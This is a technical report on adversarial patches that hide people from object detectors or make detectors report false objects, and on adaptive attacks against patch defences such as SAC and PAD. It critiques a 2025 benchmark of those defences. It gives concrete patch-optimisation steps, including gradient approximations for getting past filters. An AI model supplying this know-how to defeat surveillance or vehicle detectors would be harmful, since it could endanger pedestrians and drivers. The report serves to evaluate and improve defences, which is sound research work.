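# Adaptive attacks on adversarial patch defences for object detectors

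## How patch attacks on object detectors work, and what makes an attack adaptive

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital image, or print it and hold it up to a camera. This report concerns patches aimed at object detectors, the models that find people, vehicles and road signs in pictures from surveillance cameras and self-driving cars. A patch on cardboard can make a detector miss the person carrying it, and other patches can make it report an object that is not there.

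Most of the defences that researchers have proposed find the patch and remove it before the detector runs. Such a defence often works against patches made without knowledge of it but fails against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the patch with the defence in mind. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked defences and found that some resist adaptive attacks better than others. The reliability of that finding depends on how good the attacks were.

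The earliest patches, from 2017, targeted image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a patch did not work on detectors and introduced one that did. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a printed square about 40 cm wide could hide people from a detector. Later attacks used clothing and stickers, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of them.

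### What a detector outputs

A detector returns a list of boxes for each image, each with a class ("person", "bus") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, produces this list in a single pass. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser and predicts five boxes for each cell, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each candidate is a vector containing the box's position, width and height, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box holds any object) and one score per class. The software then drops candidates with low confidence and merges those that overlap.

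Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify them. Liu and colleagues say there are roughly 20,000 regions per image, and that this is why older classifier patches fail against detectors. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing one label, but to hide a person from a detector, they have to suppress every candidate box that covers the person.

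### How average precision and attack success rate are computed

Average precision (AP) measures detection quality on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and "AP@0.5" means that an IoU of 0.5 is enough. The evaluator sorts all detections from most to least confident and, at each point in the list, calculates precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Averaging AP over classes gives the mean AP, or mAP.

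Suppose a test set contains four people and the detector returns four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, false and correct. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and each adds a quarter to recall. The detector never finds the fourth person, who adds nothing to AP. AP is then 100 × ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 69. If a hiding patch removes the second and fourth boxes, one correct and one false detection remain, and AP falls to 25. A higher AP under a hiding attack therefore means a better defence.

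Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, so it can't be interpreted without a definition of success. For patches meant to produce a false object, *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) counted a success when the detector reported the attacker's chosen class with confidence above 0.30, in a box overlapping the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. Stricter thresholds would have given a lower rate for the same patches.

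ASR and AP can disagree. For example, a patch might lower the detector's confidence in a person from 0.9 to 0.45 in a system that raises an alarm at 0.5. The system then raises no alarm, which a surveillance operator would care about, and the attack counts as a success under ASR. But AP depends on how detections are ranked by confidence, so it may barely change if no false detection now ranks above the weakened one.

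Both measures also need a control, because any object held in front of a person hides part of the person. Thys and colleagues set the detector's threshold at 0.4 and treated its detections on clean images as ground truth, so recall without a patch was 100%. A square of random noise reduced recall to 87.14%, and their best patch reduced it to 26.46%. About 13 points of the loss therefore require no adversarial design.

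### Hiding and appearing, universal and image-specific

A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, which lowers recall, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that does not exist, which lowers precision. Both reduce AP, and one patch can carry out both attacks. Liu and colleagues trained a patch of 20 by 20 pixels to be detected as a television and placed it in the top left corner of every image. The mAP of Faster R-CNN dropped from 75.10 to 0.98 because the detector reported the "television" and little else. The patch did not need to touch the objects it suppressed, because detectors use context from a wide area around each box, so a small disturbance in one corner can affect detections elsewhere in the image.

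Attacks also differ in how many images one patch must work on. A universal patch has to work across many images. A patch printed on a shirt must be universal because the wearer cannot reprint it for every camera frame. An image-specific patch is computed for a single image, and often for a single position in it. Liu and colleagues, who used image-specific patches to test their defence SAC (Segment and Complete), call this the strictly stronger attack, because an attacker who can choose a new patch for each image can always choose the universal one. A defence that fails only against image-specific patches might therefore still work against a printed shirt.

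### The patch objective and one optimisation step

Most hiding attacks solve some version of the following problem, given here in the universal form that Zheng and colleagues use:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,C(f(A(x,\delta,t)))\,\big] + \lambda\, TV(\delta)$$

Here δ is the patch, x an image from the training set and t a random placement, which covers the angle, size and brightness of the patch. The function A pastes the patch into the image, f is the detector, and C is the detector's confidence in the object that the attacker wants to hide. The last term is a smoothness penalty known as total variation, with a weight λ:

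$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

The smoothness penalty is small when neighbouring pixels are alike and large when the patch looks like static. Thys and colleagues added a further penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For an appearing attack, the attacker replaces C with the detector's error in predicting a false box of the chosen class, and minimises this error.

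The choice of C makes a large difference. Thys and colleagues tried minimising the objectness score, the score for the class "person", and the product of the two. Minimising objectness cut recall to 26.46%, minimising the product cut it to 39.31%, and minimising the class score cut it only to 77.58%. Patches trained on the class score tended to make the detector assign the person to a different class. One of these patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one.

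One step of their procedure runs as follows.

1. The attacker runs the detector on a batch of ordinary photographs to find where the people are.
2. For each person the attacker draws a random transformation (a rotation of up to 20 degrees either way, a change of size, some noise, a shift in brightness and contrast) and pastes the transformed patch at a fixed position in the person's box.
3. The altered images go through the detector, whose weights stay frozen, and the attacker reads off the highest objectness score in each image and adds the penalties.
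4. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights, carries the derivative of this loss back through the detector and the pasting operation to the pixels of the patch.
5. An optimiser shifts each pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with other images and other random draws.

Some attacks use only the sign of the derivative in the last step. With a step size of 0.01, a pixel of value 0.60 whose derivative is positive moves to 0.59, regardless of the derivative's size. If the derivative is exactly zero, the pixel does not move, and a defence can benefit from this whether or not it was designed to.

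### The usual defence: locate, remove, detect

Most defences against patches put a filter in front of an unchanged detector. The filter first computes a score for each pixel or region that expresses how patch-like it is. It then compares the score with a threshold, which gives a mask M of ones (patch) and zeros (everything else). Finally it blanks the masked area, or repaints it with plausible content, and hands the cleaned image to the detector. With blanking, the cleaned image is

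$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - M)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In SAC, Liu and colleagues obtain the scores from a segmentation network trained on patched images and set the threshold at 0.5. Other defences get theirs from a hand-written rule about texture or from a generative model that has learned what clean images look like, but the sequence stays much the same.

With the filter in place, an attacker has two ways to hide a person. The patch can stay below the filter's threshold and reach the detector intact, or it can cause the filter to mask so much of the image that the person is masked too. A patch optimised against the detector without the filter will do either of these only by chance.

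### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the detector and the defence together.

A threat model is the set of assumptions under which a defence is claimed to work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a patch attack, the goal is to hide an object or to make one appear, and the capability is usually free choice of every pixel inside a region of limited size. For knowledge, Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows in full how the defence works, because a published or widely deployed algorithm will not stay secret. The defender may still keep a small secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system, such as random numbers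 drawn afresh for each image. The attacker then knows the distribution of these numbers but not the draw.

An attacker can have white-box access to a detector, meaning full access to the model and its parameters, and still ignore the defence. The ready-made patches in the dataset of Zheng and colleagues came from attacks of this kind, which differentiated through the detector alone. Good results against such patches do not show that a defence would withstand an attacker who has read about it, and Carlini and colleagues consider non-adaptive tests "of very limited utility".

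### A combined loss

The most direct adaptation is to add the defence's own patch score to the attacker's loss:

$$L(\delta) = L_{\text{det}}(\delta) + \mu\, S(\delta)$$

L_det is the detector's confidence in the object to be hidden, S is the score the defence uses to recognise patches, and μ is a weight. If a defence searches for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, S measures roughness, and the attacker puts more weight on smoothness. Zheng and colleagues report that this alone makes one well-known filter easier to bypass. If μ is too small, the defence detects the patch, and if it is too large, the patch evades the defence but no longer hides the object. Some defences depend on there being no value in between that works, because they look for a trait that every effective patch is thought to need.

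A combined loss can also steer the attacker towards a patch that fails. Suppose the detector reports a person when its confidence exceeds 0.5, the filter acts when the patch score exceeds 0.5, and μ is 1, so the loss is the sum of the two scores. Patch A gives a confidence of 0.30 and a patch score of 0.45, so it evades both the detector and the filter, with a loss of 0.75. Patch B gives 0.60 and 0.05, so the detector reports the person and the attack fails, but the loss is only 0.65. Gradient descent on this loss would therefore move from patch A to patch B. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a loss inconsistent. They advise attackers to optimise through the full defence directly and to add extra terms only where necessary. In this example, the attacker can fix the loss by penalising only the part of the patch score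 above 0.5, which gives patch A a loss of 0.30 and patch B a loss of 0.60.

### BPDA and the straight-through estimator

Optimising through the full defence requires a derivative at every stage, and the threshold does not supply a usable one. Suppose the filter gives the patch region a score s of 0.70 and sets the mask m to 1 because s exceeds 0.5. The attacker wants to know how the loss responds to one patch pixel p. Assume that raising p by one unit would raise s by 0.3, and that switching the mask from 0 to 1 raises the attacker's loss by 2, since the detector finds the person once the patch is gone. By the chain rule the influence of p through the mask is

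$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial p} = 2 \times 0 \times 0.3 = 0$$

The middle factor is zero because a small change in s, say from 0.70 to 0.69, leaves the mask at 1. The filter also multiplies a masked pixel by zero, so the pixel has no direct effect on the detector. Every derivative is therefore zero, so the patch doesn't change, although a patch that evades the filter may be only a few steps away.

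The straight-through estimator (STE) treats the threshold as the identity function when computing derivatives, which replaces the middle factor with 1 and makes the product 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, one step lowers the pixel by 0.3 and the score by 0.09. If the slopes stay constant, three steps lower the score from 0.70 to 0.61, 0.52 and then 0.43. The real threshold then switches the mask off, and the patch reaches the detector.

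The STE is a special case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass, so that the loss reflects what the system would actually do, and substitutes a smooth function with similar behaviour only when computing derivatives. For filters whose output closely resembles their input, such as mild denoising, the identity function is an adequate substitute. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes made the attack much weaker, and in some cases useless. Each derivative in BPDA is slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps.

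In Liu and colleagues' SAC experiments on COCO, a standard detection dataset, patches of 100 by 100 pixels reduced an undefended detector's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4. Compressing each image as a JPEG before detection raised mAP to 37.2, but it fell to 18.0 when the attackers used BPDA with the identity function as the substitute for compression. Most of the apparent protection therefore depended on the first attack not accounting for the compression.

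### EOT for random components

Some defences resize images at random, add random noise or repaint regions with a model whose output varies from run to run. A derivative computed for one random draw may then point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over draws:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(\delta)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_\delta L_r(\delta)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L_{r_i}(\delta)$$

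where r stands for the defence's randomness and r₁ to rₙ are independent draws from its distribution. If four draws give a pixel the derivatives 3, −1, 2 and 0, the average is 1, and the attacker lowers the pixel. Someone who had seen only the second draw would have raised it.

Patch attackers already use expectation over transformation (EOT) when they average over random placements, and a randomised defence adds another source of variation to that average. Each attack step then needs n passes through the defence, one for each random draw. The sampling error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. This makes attacks slow when the defence is a filter that needs seconds per image, and an evaluator who uses too few draws may conclude that a defence is robust when the attack was only too noisy to succeed. If a defence has both random and non-differentiable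 parts, EOT is easy to combine with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

### Attacks that need no gradient through the defence

A transfer attack optimises a patch on one model and tries it unchanged on another. Its success varies widely. Liu and colleagues found that a patch trained on YOLO cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 1.72, whereas Thys and colleagues reported that their person-hiding patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. These results are compatible because the patches had different objectives and training data, and they show that a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness.

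In a surrogate attack, the attacker optimises the patch on a substitute model and then tests it on the real system. The attacker chooses or builds the substitute for this purpose, for instance by training a smooth network to imitate a filter that is hard to differentiate. Success depends on how closely the substitute matches the real system on images containing the optimised patch.

Query-based attacks work on the real system and use only its outputs. Score-based versions read the confidence scores, change the patch slightly and track which changes help. Decision-based versions use only the final decision. Tramèr and colleagues found that such methods can sometimes optimise a loss that cannot be usefully differentiated. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* that these attacks need many queries. A colour patch of 100 by 100 pixels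 has 30,000 adjustable values, and probing each one in both directions would take 60,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks probe random combinations instead. Blanking hampers query-based attacks too. While the mask covers the whole patch, small changes to the patch's pixels do not change the detector's output, so the attacker has to start from a patch that already gets past the filter or make changes big enough to disturb the mask.

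### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence looks robust because its gradients are absent, noisy or misleading, although successful attacks still exist. In the threshold example above, the derivative was zero even though a working patch was three steps away. Athalye and colleagues attribute gradient masking to operations without useful derivatives, randomness at test time, and long chains of computation in which derivatives vanish or explode. These make adversarial patches harder to find with gradient-based methods but do not eliminate any of them. In the 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues attribute the resilience of some defences to gradients that are difficult to optimise and randomness that complicates the attack, but a defence that merely masks its gradients would fit the same description.

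## The 2025 benchmark that compared defences under adaptive attack

Published scores for patch defences had long been hard to compare because each research group chose its own patches, detectors and settings. Zheng and colleagues, who presented their benchmark at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025, ran eleven defences under common conditions. Two are certified defences, which come with a proof that holds under strict assumptions about the patch. The other nine are empirical, meaning that only tests support them, and the benchmark includes an adaptive attack for each. These adaptive attacks are the basis for the claim that defences hold up better when they have complex or random components or target universal patch properties, but Zheng and colleagues documented them less thoroughly than the rest of the benchmark.

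### The dataset

The dataset contains 94 patches from 13 attack methods. Eight methods produced one patch for each of 11 detectors, and the other five produced the remaining six patches. The methods are less varied than their number suggests, since three are the same attack, T-SEA, run with different optimisers, and another two come from a single paper. Zheng and colleagues applied each patch to 1,000 images from two public collections, INRIA-Person and COCO, which gave 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. For hiding attacks, they put the patch on every labelled person.

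Nearly all the patches are universal hiding patches. The attacks that produced them did not account for the defences, so the dataset on its own measures only non-adaptive robustness.

### Scores without adaptation

The table gives AP for the class "person" at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The mean is a plain average over the 11 detectors, and "lowest" is the worst result across all combinations of detector and attack. Two of the defences rely on large pretrained models. PAD uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines the regions of an image, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps.

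| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | Regions that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings, outlined with SAM | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a detector trained to find them | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
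| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class in a YOLO detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | Patches, using a trained segmentation network | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | Regions with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations inside a neural network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
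| DIFFender | Patches, using a diffusion model that also repaints them | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

Every defence raises the mean well above 30.74. The top three are within 0.6 points of one another, too close to rank. NAPGuard has the highest mean on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. Their worst cases differ more. NutNet never falls below 55.79, whereas PAD falls to 40.99 on the CenterNet detector.

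Results also vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Two of the methods, GNAP and DM-NAP, generate patches that look like ordinary pictures of dogs. These patches are weak. An undefended detector keeps an AP of 73.48 against GNAP and 71.23 against DM-NAP, compared with 33.89 against the patch of Thys and colleagues. But the defences do little against them. SAC changes AP by less than 0.2 points against either, and DIFFender lowers it by about 6 points against GNAP. NutNet similarly lowers AP against the patches on the YOLOv7 detector, from 65.14 to 63.66.

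A defence trained on example patches can also fail against a patch that nobody designed to evade it. With SAC in place, a rectangular patch called AdvCloak reduced AP to 4.17. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own dataset, excluding AdvCloak, AP under the same attack rose to 71.29. SAC's low ranking in the table is therefore partly due to its original training data.

The defences' speeds varied by a factor of several hundred, and SAC was the fastest. Adyolo and NutNet needed less than a tenth of a second per image, Zmask and NAPGuard a little under half a second, LGS about 0.8 seconds and Jedi about 3.4 seconds. DIFFender took more than a second. PAD took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for live video.

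Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at several distances, angles and light levels, collecting 540 frames. Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on these photographs too, except PAD, which many others overtook. PAD still found the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and masked them as well.

The evidence on appearing attacks is thinner because the comparison uses only one patch, optimised on YOLOv2 to look like a person. PAD and NutNet removed every false detection that counted towards AP on all six detectors. Adyolo mostly made the results worse because its YOLOv2 model classified the patch as a person and left it in place. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attacker's goal is not the main influence on how well a defence performs, but results from one patch aren't enough to establish that.

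### Tests of the same defences on other patches and images

Other researchers have since compared several of these defences, again without adaptive attacks, and ranked them differently. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested LGS, SAC, Jedi, PAD and NutNet against eleven patches on three detectors. PAD scored higher than NutNet in all 33 combinations, and in 22 of them the detector did worse with NutNet than with no defence.

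Faster R-CNN is the only detector that both studies report under the same name. Its AP averaged over the eleven patches is about 69.5 without a defence, 69.2 with NutNet and 87.0 with PAD. In the 2025 benchmark, NutNet instead scored higher than PAD, at 83.95 compared with 80.14.

Jing and Wang also co-wrote PAD, and their paper proposes a new defence, so they are not neutral. Their patches were also weaker, with an undefended average of 69.5 against 46.37 in the benchmark. When a patch is weak, a defence has less accuracy to recover, but masking harmless background still does as much damage. That can't be the whole explanation, because NutNet lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean images by only 0.1 points in their test. The two groups may have configured NutNet differently.

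Jing and colleagues also object to using AP as the only metric. They show images in which Jedi, PAD and NutNet erased faces or shop windows along with the patch. AP did not reflect this damage because the detector still found the pedestrians, but the images had lost much of their value for other uses.

The type of image also matters. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution driving scenes, where people appear small. NAPGuard's AP for locating the patch fell from 99.46 on INRIA-Person to between 42.92 and 58.15 on the driving datasets. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. Both defences are in the benchmark's top three, but their benchmark scores on 416-pixel images may not carry over to a car's camera.

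*DisPatch* (2025) tested appearing attacks on photographs of printed patches. In its three example images, PAD found every patch, SAC found one and Jedi found none. This matches the benchmark's ordering of the three defences, though three examples are very few.

### How Zheng and colleagues chose the adaptive attacks

Zheng and colleagues used different adaptive attack procedures across the nine empirical defences. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they repeated the adaptive attack from the paper that introduced each defence. They designed their own attacks for the other four.

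| Defence | Adaptive attack | Outcome described in the text |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | From SAC's own paper | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | From NutNet's own paper | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | From DIFFender's own paper | Less affected than NutNet |
| Zmask | From Zmask's own paper | Attack ineffective |
| Jedi | From Jedi's own paper | Attack ineffective |
| Adyolo | New: adds the defence's output to the attacker's loss | Affected |
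| NAPGuard | New: adds the defence's output to the attacker's loss | Affected |
| LGS | New: adds patch smoothness to the attacker's loss | Bypassed more easily than Zmask and Jedi |
| PAD | New: makes the patch resemble its surroundings, without gradients through the defence | Largely unaffected |

This report describes the outcomes in words because Zheng and colleagues published the results only as a chart, with no numerical scores in the paper or its supplement. The paper's text does not rank all nine defences. It describes PAD, Zmask, Jedi and, with more reservation, DIFFender as resilient, and SAC as a clear failure.

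### The three explanations

Of the four defences that use a trained network to find patches, only PAD stayed largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of SAM and to PAD's reliance on differences in meaning between a patch and its surroundings, which make gradients hard to optimise.

NutNet and DIFFender both use generative models. Zheng and colleagues argue that randomness makes it harder to train a patch against DIFFender, because its diffusion model gives different outputs on different runs.

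LGS, Zmask and Jedi each rely on a hand-chosen trait of patches. LGS detects abrupt pixel changes, which occur only in some patches, so an attacker can smooth them away and keep an effective patch. Zmask detects excessive activation inside the network, and Jedi detects high entropy in the image. Zheng and colleagues regard both of these as universal patch properties, which an attacker cannot suppress without weakening the patch.

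The abstract on the conference website gives "patch-level features" as this last explanation, where the published paper gives universal patch properties. The difference matters for LGS because abrupt pixel changes are plausibly a feature of a patch but not a universal one, and the adaptive attack got past LGS.

### Attacks of unequal strength

An adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's robustness, because a better attack could do more damage. Comparing two defences by their losses therefore requires attacks of similar strength, and the benchmark has no check for this.

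Each of the five attacks taken from earlier papers was designed by the people proposing the defence it targets. These researchers know their defence well, but they have little reason to keep improving an attack once the defence survives it. Repeating the attack tests whether the original result can be reproduced, but it also repeats any weakness in the original attack. Jing and colleagues also recently designed an adaptive attack on their own new defence, and they report "almost no attack effect".

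PAD's results are hard to compare with those of Adyolo and NAPGuard because Zheng and colleagues attacked it differently. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, they included the defence's output in the loss and followed the loss gradient. They judged that gradients could not be traced through SAM, which PAD uses, so for PAD they instead constrained the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and appearance. The attacker could measure how close a patch came to evading Adyolo or NAPGuard and correct it at each step, but had no such signal from PAD. They do not mention trying backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) on PAD in the supplement.

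The constraint may also have weakened the patch, because an attacker who has to match the surroundings has fewer patterns to choose from. The dog-like patches in the same dataset show how much less effective natural-looking patches can be. Suppose an ordinary patch lowers an undefended detector's AP to 30, a patch that blends in lowers it only to 74, and the scores with PAD are 76 and 74. PAD would appear to lose only 2 points under adaptive attack, but it would have done nothing against the second patch, which was too weak to do more damage. Testing each adaptive patch on the undefended detector would reveal such a case, but Zheng and colleagues give no figures for this control in the text.

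PAD's slowness is another obstacle to attacking it strongly. At 30 seconds per image, an attack of 1,000 steps with 16 images per step would need about 133 hours for the forward passes through the defence alone, compared with less than half an hour for NutNet. An evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time will therefore tend to attack a slow defence less thoroughly, and slow defences are often the complex ones. The supplement describes all the adaptive attacks in a single paragraph and omits the number of steps, the weights of the added loss terms and the number of random draws used against DIFFender, so readers cannot tell how much effort went into each attack.

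The results for DIFFender and LGS apply to modified versions of those defences. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues completed it as faithfully as they could. The original LGS smooths suspicious regions, but they replaced that step with the filling method that other defences use, because many current patches are already smooth.

### A small drop and a high final score

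A defence can lose little average precision (AP) under adaptive attack and still protect badly. The drop is its AP under ordinary patches minus its AP under adaptive ones. A filter that returns every image unchanged gives no protection, but it has no drop because there is nothing to bypass.

Anyone choosing a defence for a camera system needs the final AP scores, because a smaller drop under attack doesn't always mean better detection. DIFFender's mean AP before any adaptation is 56.23, 20.3 points below NutNet's 76.53. If an adaptive attack lowered NutNet's AP by 15 points and DIFFender's by 3, DIFFender would look far more resilient, but NutNet would still detect people better, with an AP of 61.53 against 53.23.

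The same caution applies to most of the defences that Zheng and colleagues consider robust. Zmask, Jedi and DIFFender have the three lowest means in the non-adaptive comparison. DIFFender raises the mean by about 25 points from the undefended 30.74, while NutNet raises it by about 46, so an adaptive attack has much less protection to remove from DIFFender. PAD is the only defence that combines a high non-adaptive score with a small reported drop, and the attack on it was the one that explicitly did not use the defence's gradients.

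### Explanations without controlled experiments

Each explanation rests on only one or two defences: PAD for complexity, DIFFender for randomness, and Zmask and Jedi for universal properties. The defences in each comparison also differ in many other ways. PAD has a larger model than SAC, but it also needs no training on patches, takes far longer per image and faced a different kind of attack. Unlike NutNet, DIFFender is random, but it also uses a different type of generative model and repaints the patch region instead of filling it with grey.

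Controlled experiments could separate these factors. To test randomness, an evaluator could fix DIFFender's random numbers, share them with the attacker and repeat the attack with the same budget. If the attack then succeeded much more often, randomness would be responsible for the difference. To test complexity, the evaluator could replace SAM with a smaller segmentation network and leave the rest of PAD unchanged. To test entropy, the evaluator could train patches under increasingly strict entropy limits and measure each on an undefended detector. If the property is universal, attack strength should fall steadily as the limit tightens. Zheng and colleagues report none of these experiments, so their explanations remain interpretations of the chart.

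The explanations also imply different results against stronger attackers. Complexity and randomness may only mask gradients, in which case an attacker could overcome them with better gradient approximations, more random draws or more computing time. If an effective patch needs high entropy, no amount of computing time would help an attacker against a defence that reliably detects high entropy.

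## Finding the patch with a trained network or with Segment Anything: SAC and PAD

SAC and PAD both black out the patch and pass the image to an unchanged detector, but in the 2025 benchmark SAC failed under adaptive attack and PAD largely withstood it. SAC locates patches with a small network trained on example patches. PAD needs no examples, because it computes two hand-designed statistics across the image and takes its outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM). Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resilience partly to SAM's complexity, but SAM plays no part in judging which regions are patches.

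### How SAC finds a patch

SAC's segmenter is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image through several layers to gather context and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. It outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, they attacked a detector to produce 55,000 images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, and trained the U-Net on most of them to reproduce the true patch mask M. The loss was binary cross-entropy:

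$$L_{\text{BCE}}(\hat{M}, M) = -\sum_{i,j}\big[M_{ij}\log \hat{M}_{ij} + (1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat{M}_{ij})\big]$$

A patch pixel adds 0.11 to this loss if the network assigns it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if the network assigns it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

The second stage, self adversarial training, prepares the segmenter for attackers who target it. For each training image x and position l, Liu and colleagues optimised a patch P to make the segmenter's error as large as possible, and then updated the segmenter's weights θ to find that patch:

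$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{BCE}}(PS_\theta(x),0)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_P L_{\text{BCE}}(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),M)\big]$$

PS is the segmenter and A pastes the patch. The first term, with a weight λ of 0.3, trains the segmenter to mark nothing on clean images. This stage doesn't involve the detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors. Liu and colleagues used the segmenter with a second detector, SSD, without retraining.

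### What the shape-completion guarantee covers

An attacker may still cause the segmenter to miss part of a patch. SAC therefore adds shape completion, which assumes that the patch is a square of one of several known sizes. It slides a square of each size s across the image and counts the pixels where the square and the segmenter's mask differ. If the count is at most γs², where γ is a tolerance, it adds the whole square to the final mask.

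A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows 1,000 errors. Suppose the segmenter misses 700 pixels of the patch and wrongly marks 300 pixels of background. The square at the patch's true position then differs from the mask at exactly 1,000 pixels, which is within the tolerance. SAC therefore masks the entire square, including the 700 missed pixels, and would do the same if the segmenter had got any other 1,000 pixels wrong. SAC also masks a little background, because neighbouring squares can fall within the tolerance too. If the segmentation is perfect, a square shifted sideways by k pixels differs from the mask at 200 × k pixels, so SAC masks an extra border of up to five pixels.

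The patch's true size has to be on SAC's list, which for the COCO photographs is 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. SAC finds nothing if the tolerance is too low and masks large areas of background if it is too high, so it tries 0.1 first, then 0.37, 0.56 and so on, and stops at the first value that yields a mask.

An attacker can exploit this search. If a patch of 100 by 100 pixels causes the segmenter to mark only a 25 by 25 square inside it, that square exactly matches one of the assumed sizes. The search then stops immediately with a mask of about 725 pixels, and about 93% of the patch reaches the detector. The guarantee does not apply because the segmenter mislabels 9,375 pixels.

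The guarantee also assumes one patch per image. Suppose an image contains two widely separated patches, each 100 by 100 pixels, and the segmenter outlines both perfectly. When shape completion tests the square over either patch, it counts the other patch's 10,000 pixels as errors. The error ratio is then 1, which exceeds every tolerance in the search, so shape completion returns nothing. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that adds the segmenter's own mask to the completed one, which would still remove both patches.

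### SAC's own adaptive test

Liu and colleagues attacked the detector and SAC together, using a straight-through estimator (STE) for the segmenter's threshold and those in shape completion. They optimised each patch for one image and one position, taking 200 steps of size 0.01. They tested on COCO and on xView, a collection of overhead images. The table shows mAP under this attack with 100 by 100 pixel patches as they added SAC's components one at a time.

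| Version | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter after the first training stage | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion (full SAC) | 44.0 | 22.1 |

Adapting the attack to the full defence lowered mAP by only about one point on each dataset, from 45.0 on COCO and 23.2 on xView under patches optimised without regard to SAC. On COCO, most of the protection came from self adversarial training, which has no guarantee, and shape completion added 3.5 points.

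Liu and colleagues tried other versions of the attack. Extending the STE to the search over tolerances usually weakened the attack. Replacing one threshold with a smooth approximation of a maximum also weakened it, probably because the attacker was then optimising a function slightly different from the real one. They reported results for the strongest version they found, which is good practice, but all these versions use the same detector loss and differ only in how they obtain derivatives.

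They tested SAC against printed patches on a public set of 138 photographs. The patches were made without knowledge of SAC, which lowered the attack success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs).

### Why SAC still failed in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues say they repeated SAC's original adaptive attack, but they found the defence easy to bypass. They do not explain why their result differs from the original, though differences between the two tests could account for it.

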